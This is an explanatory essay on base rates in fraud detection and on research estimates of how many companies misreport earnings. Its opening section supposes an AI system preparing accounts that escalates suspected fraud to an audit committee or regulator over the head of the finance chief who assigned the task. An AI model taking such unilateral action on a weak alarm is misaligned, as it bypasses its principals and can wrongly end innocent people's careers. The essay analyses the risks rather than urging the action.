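# Base rates of executive fraud and the false alarms of automated suspicion

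## Why an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags

An AI system that reads a company's records may flag a senior executive, such as a chief executive or finance chief, as a likely fraudster. Whether the flag is probably right depends on how well the system separates guilty executives from innocent ones and on how common guilt is among the executives it reviews. Suppose it reviews 1,000 executives, 20 of whom have committed fraud (this 2% rate is illustrative, and a real one has to come from data on companies). If the system flags 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, it flags 18 guilty executives and 98 innocent ones. This means 18 of the 116 flags, or about 15.5%, are right.

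| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Even when the detector works properly, most of the officers it flags are innocent. Innocent officers outnumber guilty ones by 49 to 1, so the tenth of innocent officers it flags is a much larger group than the nine-tenths of guilty officers it catches.

The arithmetic matters for AI because a system might escalate, which means reporting suspected misconduct to someone other than the person who gave it the task. Suppose a finance chief asks a system to prepare the quarterly accounts, and the system finds revenue booked on goods that never shipped. It would be escalating if it wrote to the board's audit committee or a regulator, but not if it told only the finance chief. A company might want escalation because the person who assigned the work may be the one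 falsifying the books, and a system that reports only to that person is no safeguard. The company also has reason to fear escalation, because an accusation can set off an investigation and end a finance chief's career even if no wrongdoing is found. The system may have seen only the files, not a side agreement that explains an odd entry. Copies of one system working in many companies can also repeat the same mistake in all of them.

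### The error rates, and Bayes' rule

The four inner cells of the table have standard names. Swets (2000), in a review of yes-or-no diagnosis, calls a correct alarm a true positive and a correct silence a true negative. An alarm on an innocent person is a false positive, and silence about a guilty one is a false negative. The measures that matter for judging an alarm are all ratios built from these cells:

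- The base rate is the share of a stated group in which the misconduct is present, before any evidence about the particular case. Here it is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of guilty cases in which the detector raises an alarm: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases in which the detector raises an alarm: 98 out of 980, or 10%. Medical writers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 90% here.
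- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 18 out of 116, or 15.5%.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if innocent. For an alarm it is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, so 90% over 10%, or 9.

Sensitivity and precision have the same numerator, the 18 guilty people the detector flagged. The denominator is everyone guilty for sensitivity and everyone flagged for precision. Most of the confusion about detectors comes from mixing up the two.

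A vendor could truthfully call this detector "90% accurate" in three senses: it catches 90% of the guilty, clears 90% of the innocent, and classifies 900 of the 1,000 officers correctly. An accused officer, or a board deciding what to do about one, would want to know what share of the flagged officers are guilty, which none of these figures measures. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide, since a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 98% of these officers correctly and catch nobody.

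Bayes' rule is the general form of the calculation, and it is simplest in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a randomly chosen officer is guilty are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The detector then picks out a smaller group, taking 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. The odds inside that group are

(20 × 0.9) to (980 × 0.1), which is 18 to 98.

The starting odds have been multiplied by 0.9/0.1, the likelihood ratio. So

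odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

or 1/49 × 9 = 9/49. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the guilty part by the total: 9/(9 + 49) = 15.5%, as the counts gave. Nothing depends on there being 1,000 officers. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same rule applies when the detector doesn't flag an officer. An innocent officer is nine times as likely as a guilty one to go unflagged, so the lack of an alarm divides the odds of guilt by 9, leaving them at 1 to 441. This matches the 2 guilty and 882 innocent officers in the table's second row.

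The odds form separates the detector's accuracy from the base rate among the people it reviews. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, an article on explaining test results to patients, illustrates this with a prenatal screen for chromosomal abnormalities. These abnormalities affect about 1 pregnancy in 1,000 among 20-year-old mothers and 1 in 38 among 42-year-olds. With the same screen, a positive result is correct 2% of the time in the younger group and 34% of the time in the older group.

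It also shows how strong evidence must be to make an accusation probable. From a 2% base rate, evidence must be 49 times as likely under guilt as under innocence to reach even odds. One piece of evidence may be that strong, or the likelihood ratios of several weaker pieces may multiply to 49. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, a set of teaching slides for psychologists, works through a test with a likelihood ratio of 8.75. A positive result means an 8% chance of disorder in a clinic with a 1% base rate and a 74% chance in a clinic with a 25% base rate. If a second test with a likelihood ratio of 14 is also positive, the probability in the 25% clinic rises to 98%. In the 1% clinic, the same two results would give about 55%.

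Multiplying like this works only if the tests are independent, and Vrieze notes that independent, valid evidence is rare. In company records, for example, an invoice, the ledger entry copied from it and the email that mentions the entry can look like three pieces of evidence, but if the invoice has an innocent explanation, so do the other two.

### From psychological tests to spies

Psychologists worked this out for their own tests in the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to show the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, extended the point into a standard for psychological tests in general. A cutting score is the score above which a clinician gives the diagnosis. They argued that a test with its cutting score is worth using only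 if it produces more correct decisions than a clinician could reach from the base rates alone, for instance by giving every patient the more common diagnosis. For most published tests, nobody could tell whether they met this standard because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, base rates were "virtually never reported".

Some real tests fail that standard. Vrieze tabulates results for one scale of the MMPI, a long-established personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested had the condition, a cutoff score of 90 classified 82% of people correctly, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 55%. When only 16% had it, the same cutoff classified 74% correctly, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 84%.

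This standard is too harsh for fraud detection because it counts every error as equally bad. The detector in the officer example also fails it, since the detector is 90% accurate and accusing nobody would be 98% accurate. Yet the detector narrows 1,000 people down to 116, among whom guilt is nearly eight times as common as in the full group, and that list would help an auditor with limited time. The standard does show that overall accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector.

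The same problem next came up in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Only 2 in every 100,000 records would then relate to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be correct. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce the share of correct alarms only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, with about a hundred false alarms a day alongside the two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such systems much more than the ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson compared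 had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

The installation was hypothetical, and Axelsson called the probabilities subjective. Fraud among officers is also far more common than attacks among log records, so a fraud detector doesn't need as low a false-alarm rate. At a 2% base rate and 90% sensitivity, half the alarms are correct if the false-alarm rate is about 1.8%. But that rate is per officer, and Axelsson's concern about the unit of analysis, or what counts as one case, applies here too. Suppose a system checks 1,000 documents for each officer and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on each. If those errors are independent, the system will wrongly flag about 9.5% of innocent officers, close to the 10% in the opening example.

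Axelsson also considered how people respond to alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device well before half its alarms are false. A sensitive detector with poor precision can therefore fail because nobody acts on its correct alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, explains that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead of an automatic response to each signal.

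The best-known version of the argument concerns people under suspicion, so it resembles the case of an accused officer. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined lie-detector screening of staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which was higher than the evidence supported. The examiners can choose how suspicious a chart must look to count as a failure.

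| | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Loyal employees among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that catches most spies | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Setting that limits false alarms | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the suspicious setting, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. At the strict setting, the share rises to roughly one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their clearances. The strict setting still classifies 9,953 of the 10,000 employees correctly (over 99.5%), while passing everybody without a test would be 99.9% correct. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires a more accurate test, and an appendix to the National Research Council report tabulates how greater accuracy lowers the number of false positives for each true one.

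The Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for employee screening. It said that agencies that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, never as grounds for action against the employee. It compared this with medicine, where doctors seldom screen for very rare conditions, and do so only with a far more accurate test or with a better follow-up test to check the positives. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, but someone can usually check a suspicion of accounting fraud by finding out whether the goods shipped or the bank balance exists. An alarm that leads only to such checks does less harm than one that goes straight to a regulator.

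### Why the mistake comes naturally

Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as the chance that a patient with the sign had the disorder. Researchers have since documented this mistake many times, often in doctors. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a typical example, a question that Eddy put to about 100 physicians. A patient has a 1% risk of breast cancer before a mammogram. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and correctly clears 90.4% of women without cancer. Her result comes back malignant. The chance that she has cancer is 7.7%, but someone who confuses that chance with the test's sensitivity will say 79%.

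Hoffrage and Gigerenzer tested clinicians on such problems. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that when the problems were stated as conditional probabilities, as they normally are in medical texts, clinicians answered correctly in only 10% of cases and often gave the sensitivity instead.

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a 1993 study, is evidence that the error also occurs outside artificial word problems. Its subjects were trying to judge personality accurately and supplied the base rates themselves. They still treated the probability of one thing given another as equal to its reverse, even though their own answers implied that the two things were not equally common. Still, *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of this research, reports general agreement that people reason better when a problem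 shows how the groups nest inside one another, as counts of people do. A board that reads "18 of these 116 alarms will be right" is more likely to respond sensibly than one that reads "90% sensitivity".

The board still has to decide which base rate to use. The philosopher Isaac Levi (2010) made a related point in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, a commentary on the psychological literature. He distinguished between being permitted and being required to take a base rate as one's own probability, and stressed that which of these applies is connected to how precise the rate is and what one knows about the group behind it. An officer belongs to many groups: all officers, officers of small technology companies, officers whose auditor has just resigned. Narrower groups fit the case better but usually have less data, and the choice of group can matter as much as the quality of the detector.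 If the officer comes from a group in which 10% are guilty, the alarm that was right 15.5% of the time is right half the time.

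## Estimating how many companies misreport, including those never caught

Real base rates have to start with companies, because courts, auditors and regulators record misconduct company by company, and their records hold only what somebody caught. About 4% of companies on the two main US stock exchanges restate their earnings each year, which means withdrawing published figures and correcting them. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, points out that this 4% fits a world in which every company misstates its earnings and only 4% ever have to correct them. It fits equally well a world in which 4% misstate their earnings and all of them have to. (GAAP is the US accounting rulebook.)

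The two unknowns are tied together by a simple identity:

share caught = share committing fraud × detection likelihood

The detection likelihood is the share of frauds that anyone catches. Dividing the share of companies caught committing fraud by the detection likelihood gives the base rate. Suppose 3% of companies are caught. If one fraud in three is caught, 9% of companies are committing fraud, and if one in ten is caught, 30% are. Researchers can count the frauds that were caught but not the ones that stayed hidden, so they have to estimate the detection likelihood indirectly.

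### Arthur Andersen's collapse as an experiment

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many companies misreport, including those never caught, by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen audited about one-fifth of large US public companies in 2001. In October of that year, Enron acknowledged that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was inquiring into its partnerships, and within weeks the press was asking what else Andersen had missed. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for any problems they might be inheriting. Journalists were looking too, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Nobody had expected the collapse, so a company already falsifying its accounts couldn't have planned for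 the extra attention.

The sample is 353 US public companies that Andersen audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it did not, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Leaving out later frauds prevents deterrence from distorting the comparison.

Turning the counts into a detection likelihood takes two assumptions. One is equal guilt: before the collapse, fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. The other is full exposure: the new scrutiny brought every fraud among the former clients to light. Call the common rate of fraud *p* and the normal detection likelihood *d*. Among former Andersen clients, the share caught is then *p* × 1. Among the other companies it is *p* × *d*. Dividing the second by the first gives

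(*p* × *d*) / *p* = *d*

so the rate of fraud cancels out, and the detection likelihood is simply the share caught at other companies over the share caught at former Andersen clients.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of caught misconduct. "Auditor-detected fraud" is securities fraud that surfaced because an auditor resigned, qualified its opinion or blew the whistle. The restatements leave out clerical errors. The class actions are investors' suits alleging that a company misled them, and the SEC actions are cases in its series of accounting and auditing releases. The published totals and ratios imply these counts:

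| Kind of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-detected fraud | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting actions | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Full exposure is most plausible for misconduct that a new auditor would find. It is much less plausible for a case like that of the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not disclosed that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. It is also less plausible for SEC actions, since Dyck and colleagues argue that the agency had little to gain from pursuing a defunct auditor. Their best estimate of the share of fraud that is detected therefore pools only auditor-detected fraud and restatements. That share is 0.33,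 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three stay hidden. Pooling all four kinds gives 0.38.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's former clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, despite the firm's reputation for bad auditing. Andersen's conviction was for obstruction of justice rather than for its audits, and it was unanimously overturned on appeal. Earlier studies had found that its clients were no more likely to restate their accounts than similar companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups again for 1998–2000. Former clients had slightly fewer class actions and SEC actions and slightly more restatements (16.4% against 13.7%), but chance could explain each of these differences. The comparison covers only fraud that was caught, so it tests the assumption only if both groups had similar odds of being caught.

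The placebo test is a better check. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for frauds that came to light in 2004–2006, when the special attention to former Andersen clients should have faded. Those companies should still have produced more cases if they or their industries were more prone to fraud, and fewer if the earlier scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that were coming anyway. The ratio was 0.98 for SEC actions and 1.12 for restatements, where 1 means no difference. For class actions it was 0.63, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1 but closer to the 0.47 in the original comparison, so the placebo test does little to support the class-action result. There was no placebo result for auditor-detected fraud.

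### What the detection likelihood implies

Dividing the caught share by 0.33 gives the share of large companies with misconduct under way in an average year between 1998 and 2005, a period that covers one full business cycle:

| What counts as misconduct | Caught | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misreporting that auditors can detect | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.8–3.3% |
| Accounting conduct of the kind the SEC pursues | 2.6% | 8% | 6–11% |
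| Alleged securities fraud | 3.4% | 10% | 7–14% |
| Misreporting beyond clerical error | 13.5% | 41% | 30–55% |

(The interval in the top row comes from the same division; Dyck and colleagues report the other three.)

All four rows use the same detection likelihood, so the 16-fold difference between their totals comes from how they define misconduct. An AI system that warned "something in these accounts is materially wrong" would start from a base rate of about 41%, while one that alleged severe misreporting would start from 2.5%. Dyck and colleagues don't treat the 41% as severe misreporting, because they had no filter to remove inconsequential cases. Other data suggest that many cases are inconsequential. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) examined 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate manipulation, and found that the largest fifth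 accounted for 92% of the total amount misstated.

The rate also moves with the economy. For alleged securities fraud, it was 8.7% in 1998–1999, 14.6% during the peak of the boom and its aftermath in 2000–2001, and 7.0% by 2004–2005. When Dyck and colleagues ran the experiment on 7,553 smaller companies, the detection likelihood for class actions was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for larger companies. Lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much, so more of the fraud at small companies is probably missing from this kind of data.

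### How far to trust the 10%

Dyck and colleagues call the commonly quoted 10% figure a lower bound, because the scrutiny of former Andersen clients surely missed some frauds. If it exposed only 80% of those clients' frauds, the true detection likelihood would be 0.27 instead of 0.33, and the 10% would become nearly 13%.

That argument works for each kind of misconduct separately, but the 10% estimate mixes two kinds. It divides the number of class actions by a detection likelihood that comes from restatements and auditor-detected fraud. Using the class actions' own ratio of 0.47 gives 7.2%. Perhaps 0.47 is too high, for the reason given in the Sotheby's case. But investors' lawyers may also catch a larger share of securities fraud than auditors catch of bad accounting, in which case 10% is too high. The experiment itself supports a floor of about 7% for alleged securities fraud.

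The estimate could also be too high because the method assumes that extra scrutiny uncovers only real misconduct. A new auditor that wants to distance itself from Andersen might restate an entry that another auditor would have defended, and lawyers might be quicker to sue a company whose old auditor was disgraced. Each such false alarm among the 353 would lower the ratio and raise the estimated prevalence.

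The estimate also depends on small counts. Auditors detected only 21 of the frauds, 7 of them at former Andersen clients. If the new auditors had found five instead of seven, the detection likelihood for that category would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it to 0.59, which is no longer distinguishable from 1. The restatement ratio is much steadier, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region Dyck and colleagues remove. The 0.33 therefore depends mostly on restatements, which are weaker evidence of fraud than anything else in the table. The confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the detection likelihood.

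The data also don't establish intent, and fraud legally requires a misrepresentation that is both material and deliberate. The 10% is a rate of serious allegations that companies paid to settle. Dyck and colleagues excluded suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which should remove most of the frivolous ones. The remaining suits all settled, partly because insurance for directors and officers doesn't cover those whom a court convicts.

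*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) compares the standard databases with hand-collected histories of 1,099 SEC cases. In the restatement database that Dyck and colleagues used, 98% of entries had led to no fraud charge from the SEC or the Justice Department. The figure was 90% for class actions and 46% for the SEC's accounting releases. If only restatements that led to a charge counted, the 41% would shrink to about 1%. That would be too low, because the SEC has the budget to pursue only some of the frauds it could, and the absence of a charge doesn't show that a company is innocent. The class-action database also omitted 17% of the entries it should have held, and the SEC series omitted half. In the SEC series, the omissions roughly offset the entries that led to no fraud charge, so the 8% may be less distorted than the 10% or the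 41%.

Finally, the data are old. Most of the frauds began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audits and company accounts, and Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the law reduced fraud. Evidence about later years has to come from other methods.

### Asking executives

Surveys avoid the detection problem, since an executive may know about misconduct that no outsider ever found. Dichev and co-authors interviewed 12 finance chiefs and surveyed 169 more at public companies and 206 at private ones. According to Audit Analytics' summary, *The Misrepresentation of Earnings; by Dichev et al*, most of those interviewed believed that about one company in five intentionally misrepresents its earnings, by about 10 cents on the dollar. Dyck and colleagues quote 18% for the public-company group. These figures are opinions about other people's companies, and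 they cover "managing" earnings, which can include choices that the accounting rules allow, so they can't be used as a fraud rate.

*Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation* (Herbold, 2025) describes a newer survey by Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg, in which nearly 1,000 senior executives answered questions about their own companies covering 2018 to 2023. The companies were all in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. None of the executives admitted to accounting fraud, but nearly 27% admitted that their company had manipulated earnings in some way, most often by legal means such as delaying maintenance to hit a quarterly target.

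The researchers then used a list experiment, which lets people answer without exposing themselves. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, for example about the length of their commute, and report only how many are true. The other half see the same list plus a statement that they know of a deliberate, material misrepresentation in their company's accounts in the past five years. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the estimated share who counted the extra statement. For example, averages of 1.5 and 1.624 would give 12.4%, which was the actual estimate for accounting fraud.

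This is the best recent figure, and it suggests that fraud did not disappear after Sarbanes-Oxley, but it is noisy. If individual counts vary by about one statement either way, which is a guess, a comparison of two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. The figure also covers five years. The frauds in Dyck and colleagues' SEC data lasted about three years on average, so a five-year window would include frauds that began over about eight years. A rate of 12.4% over the window then corresponds to roughly 5% of companies at any one time, or somewhat more if executives don't know about every fraud in their own company.

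### Modelling the hidden cases

Other researchers have tried to estimate undetected fraud from patterns in detected fraud. In a 2010 study of 3,297 companies that went public between 1995 and 2005, Wang and co-authors used a model with two linked equations, one for whether a company commits fraud and one for whether that fraud is detected. The data identify only companies that committed fraud and were caught, so estimating the two separately requires some factor that affects committing fraud but not detection, or the reverse. Dyck and colleagues interpret the model's results as a fraud rate of 10% to 15%.

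Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, doubt that such models can separate the equations without relying on their own assumptions. They tested a 2013 version by Wang on artificial companies whose true rates they knew. It did very well when the artificial data had the exact mathematical form that the model assumes, but its estimates were badly wrong when they changed the form. Nobody knows whether data from real companies have the assumed form.

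Hahn and colleagues stated their assumption about detection and tested how much changing it affected their estimate. They used 25,889 yearly records of profitable US companies from 2004 to 2010, of which 0.5% had drawn an SEC accounting action. They assumed that the SEC discovers 30% of misconduct on average, and more at companies that the press covers heavily and in industries where employees can earn a reward for reporting. Dividing 0.5% by 30% would give a misconduct rate of 1.7%. Their model instead divides company by company and allows for uncertainty about each one's chance of discovery, which raises the estimate. It never exceeded 15% in any version they tried.

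Dyck and colleagues list this as an estimate of 15%, but in the 2014 paper 15% is a ceiling that depends on the assumed 30%. That assumption is close to the Andersen result of 0.33, so compatible conclusions are unsurprising. Hahn and colleagues themselves say that the data contain limited information, that the rest comes from assumptions about detection, and that studies with similar assumptions will get similar answers. Hahn and colleagues' starting rate of 0.5% is about a fifth of the 2.6% that Dyck and colleagues report for the same type of SEC action, probably because the Hahn sample included small companies, covered later years and left out companies that were losing money.

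Zakolyukina modeled a chief executive who can gain by inflating earnings and selling shares at the higher price, but risks a penalty if the company later has to restate. Zakolyukina then estimated the detection probability and penalty that would make the model match the restatements, pay and share prices seen at US companies between 2003 and 2010. The estimated probability of detection was only 2.95% a year, or 13.91% over five years. Because detection is so unlikely, 60% of chief executives in the model misstate earnings at least once, and between 2% and 22% start doing so in any given year.

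Later papers have cited figures that differ from those in the published article. Dyck and colleagues cite the 2018 article for the claim that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a detection likelihood of 0.06. Those figures come from the abstract of a 2014 working paper, as listed on Chicago Booth's *Faculty & Research* page, and the published version lowered the 73% to 60%. Cheynel and colleagues cite the article for 10% to 22% of firms misreporting each year, but its abstract gives a range of 2% to 22%, which refers to executives who start misreporting. In both versions, the headline percentage is the share of executives who misstate earnings at least once over a period of years, so it is not comparable with Dyck and colleagues' 10%, which is for any one year. It is also uncertain which restatements were deliberate, so the model treats those that disclose more serious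 problems, such as errors in recording revenue, as more likely to be intentional.

### Counting a detector's alarms as frauds

Another approach is to train a detector on known frauds, run it on every company and count how many look fraudulent. Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, did this with a large database of enforcement actions. Their detector has an AUC of 0.78, so it ranks a random guilty company above a random innocent one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results imply that 22.3% of listed US companies are misrepresenting their finances in an average year. An earlier version, Karpoff, Koski and colleagues (2020), *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation*, defines this as misrepresentation that regulators could punish, and puts the average violation at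 3.1 years. At that length, about 7% of companies would begin a violation each year.

Beneish and co-authors used a formula that rates the risk of misreporting from a company's financial statements. Dyck and colleagues report that it identified 71% of the most important accounting scandals in a test on new cases. Applied to all companies from 1997 to 2005, it produced an estimate that 18% were committing fraud each year.

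The trouble is that a detector's alarms include its false alarms. The detector in the opening example flagged 116 officers out of 1,000, and anyone who took its alarms as a count of frauds would have reported a rate of 11.6% when the truth was 2%. In general,

share flagged = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

with *p*, *s* and *f* as in the formula for precision. Solving for the base rate gives

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

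If a detector catches 71% of the companies that misreport and flags 18% of all companies, the estimated share that misreport depends on its false-alarm rate. That share is about 20% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, 13% if it is 10%, and 5% if it is 15%. At a false-alarm rate of 18%, the flags are consistent with no fraud at all. Estimating the base rate from the share flagged therefore requires knowing the false-alarm rate, which can only be measured on a group of companies known to be innocent. No such group exists, because some companies that look innocent have misreported without being caught. Overcounting is a real risk, since two of the best-known formulas, the M-score and the F-score, flagged about 60% and 40% of the large companies in Dyck and colleagues' sample.

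At an AUC of 0.78, the scores of guilty and innocent companies overlap considerably, so the 22.3% figure will depend heavily on the cutoff. Using that figure as the base rate for judging another detector's alarms would be circular, because the first detector's false alarms would make the second's look more believable.

### Choosing among the estimates

| Source | What it counts | Period it covers | Estimate |
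|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Severe misreporting that auditors can detect | One year | 2.5% |
| Dyck and colleagues | Alleged securities fraud | One year | 10% |
| Wang and co-authors | Fraud at newly public companies | Not directly comparable | 10–15% |
| Hahn and colleagues | Conduct that would draw an SEC accounting action | One year | At most 15% |
| Zakolyukina | Chief executives who misstate earnings | Starting in a year | 2–22% |
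| Zakolyukina | Chief executives who misstate earnings | Ever | 60% |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Misrepresentation regulators could punish | One year | 22.3% |
| Dichev and co-authors | Finance chiefs' beliefs about other companies | Unspecified | 18–20% |
| Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg | Accounting fraud that executives know of | Five years | 12.4% |

The numbers in the right-hand column count different things over different periods, and some share assumptions, so the several between 10% and 20% don't establish that the true rate is about 15%. For misconduct serious enough to justify accusing an officer, a range from 2.5% to 10% of large companies in any one year seems reasonable. The low end covers severe misreporting, and the high end covers alleged securities fraud of every kind, including omissions unrelated to the accounts. The five-year survey's estimate, once converted to roughly 5%,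 falls in the middle. A higher number is defensible if most hidden fraud is of the type Zakolyukina models, though much of that would be misstatement too small to interest a regulator.

### Why fewer cases don't mean less fraud

The latest enforcement figures are a poor basis for updating these estimates, because they would suggest that accounting fraud had nearly vanished. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* reports that the SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in calendar year 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. It began 31 in 2024, according to *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Drop Sharply in 2025* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026). A broader count, of all SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, fell from 56 in fiscal year 2025 to 16 in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. The previous low, in a database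 that starts in fiscal 2010, was 37, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). Half of the 16 actions concerned companies' reporting and disclosure.

The timing of the fall points to a change at the SEC rather than a drop in misreporting. A new administration took over in January 2025, and NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* reports that 93% of the fiscal 2025 actions against public companies came before then. The law firm Jones Day counted 19 financial reporting cases before the change of administration and seven afterwards, though its *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* warns against reading too much into the difference.

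The SEC has described the change as deliberate. In its results for fiscal 2025, the agency (2026) criticised its previous leadership for running up numbers and said it was concentrating on fraud, where a case can take two years or more to produce results. It had also closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations. When total actions fell again, from 456 to 348 in fiscal 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in the announcement of those results (SEC, 2026) that counts were not the only or most telling measure. The numbers may rise again, also because of decisions made within the SEC. Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) reports that cases about companies' reporting fell from about 18% of actions in the first half of fiscal 2026 to about 10% in the third quarter, and that in August the SEC set up a new unit for accounting and financial reporting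 fraud.

By the identity at the start of this section, the share of companies caught can fall because fewer commit fraud or because the detection likelihood drops. Suppose the 31 actions in 2024 covered a third of the frauds of their type, which would put the total at about 93. If the number of frauds stayed the same in 2025, that year's 10 actions covered about one in nine. Dividing those 10 actions by the old detection likelihood of 0.33 would give an estimate of about 30 frauds, wrongly suggesting that fraud had fallen by two-thirds in a year. Since frauds last about three years and cases take about two years to build, even a real fall in fraud would take years to show up in the counts.

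Investors, auditors and employees expose fraud too, not only the SEC. Between 2001 and 2014, the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting releases a year, while investors filed about 220 class actions. The overall likelihood of detecting fraud has therefore probably fallen by less than the SEC figures alone suggest, though nobody has repeated the Andersen estimate for these years. Weaker enforcement might also increase fraud. In the model of Cheynel and colleagues, managers start with small frauds to learn whether they will be caught, and commit larger ones if they are not.

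## From a company's rate to a rate for one executive

Between 2.5% and 10% of large companies may be committing serious misreporting or securities fraud in a given year, but assessing an accusation against one executive requires a rate for individuals. The best-known figures on people who commit fraud at work come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. These figures describe fraudsters in detail but don't include a base rate, the share of people who commit fraud.

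### What the examiners' survey counts

For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners each described the largest case of occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud here means fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

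| Perpetrator's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The 16% is a share of the people examiners caught. A base rate would require the total number of executives, guilty and innocent, at all the organisations where examiners might have found a case, and the survey doesn't include that number. If there were 10,000 executives at those organisations, the 333 frauds by owners or executives for which the survey has loss figures would mean that examiners caught 3.3% of them, compared with 0.03% if there were a million.

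Asking examiners for their largest case also raises the proportion of executives, so the 16% probably overstates executives' share of all the fraud that examiners see. An examiner who had handled twenty petty thefts and one fraud by a finance chief would probably describe the finance chief. In the survey, 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. ACFE concludes that fraudsters have "moved up the org chart" since its first report in 1996, when 12% were owners or executives and 58% were employees, but those shares would also shift if organisations had stopped hiring examiners for small thefts.

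Most of these cases also have little to do with company accounts. Financial statement fraud, the category closest to misreporting, appeared in 6% of them, with a median misstatement of $1 million. Theft or misuse of the organisation's assets appeared in 90% (one case can fall into several categories). Even when the perpetrator worked in top management, only 20% of cases involved financial statement fraud, while 66% involved corruption.

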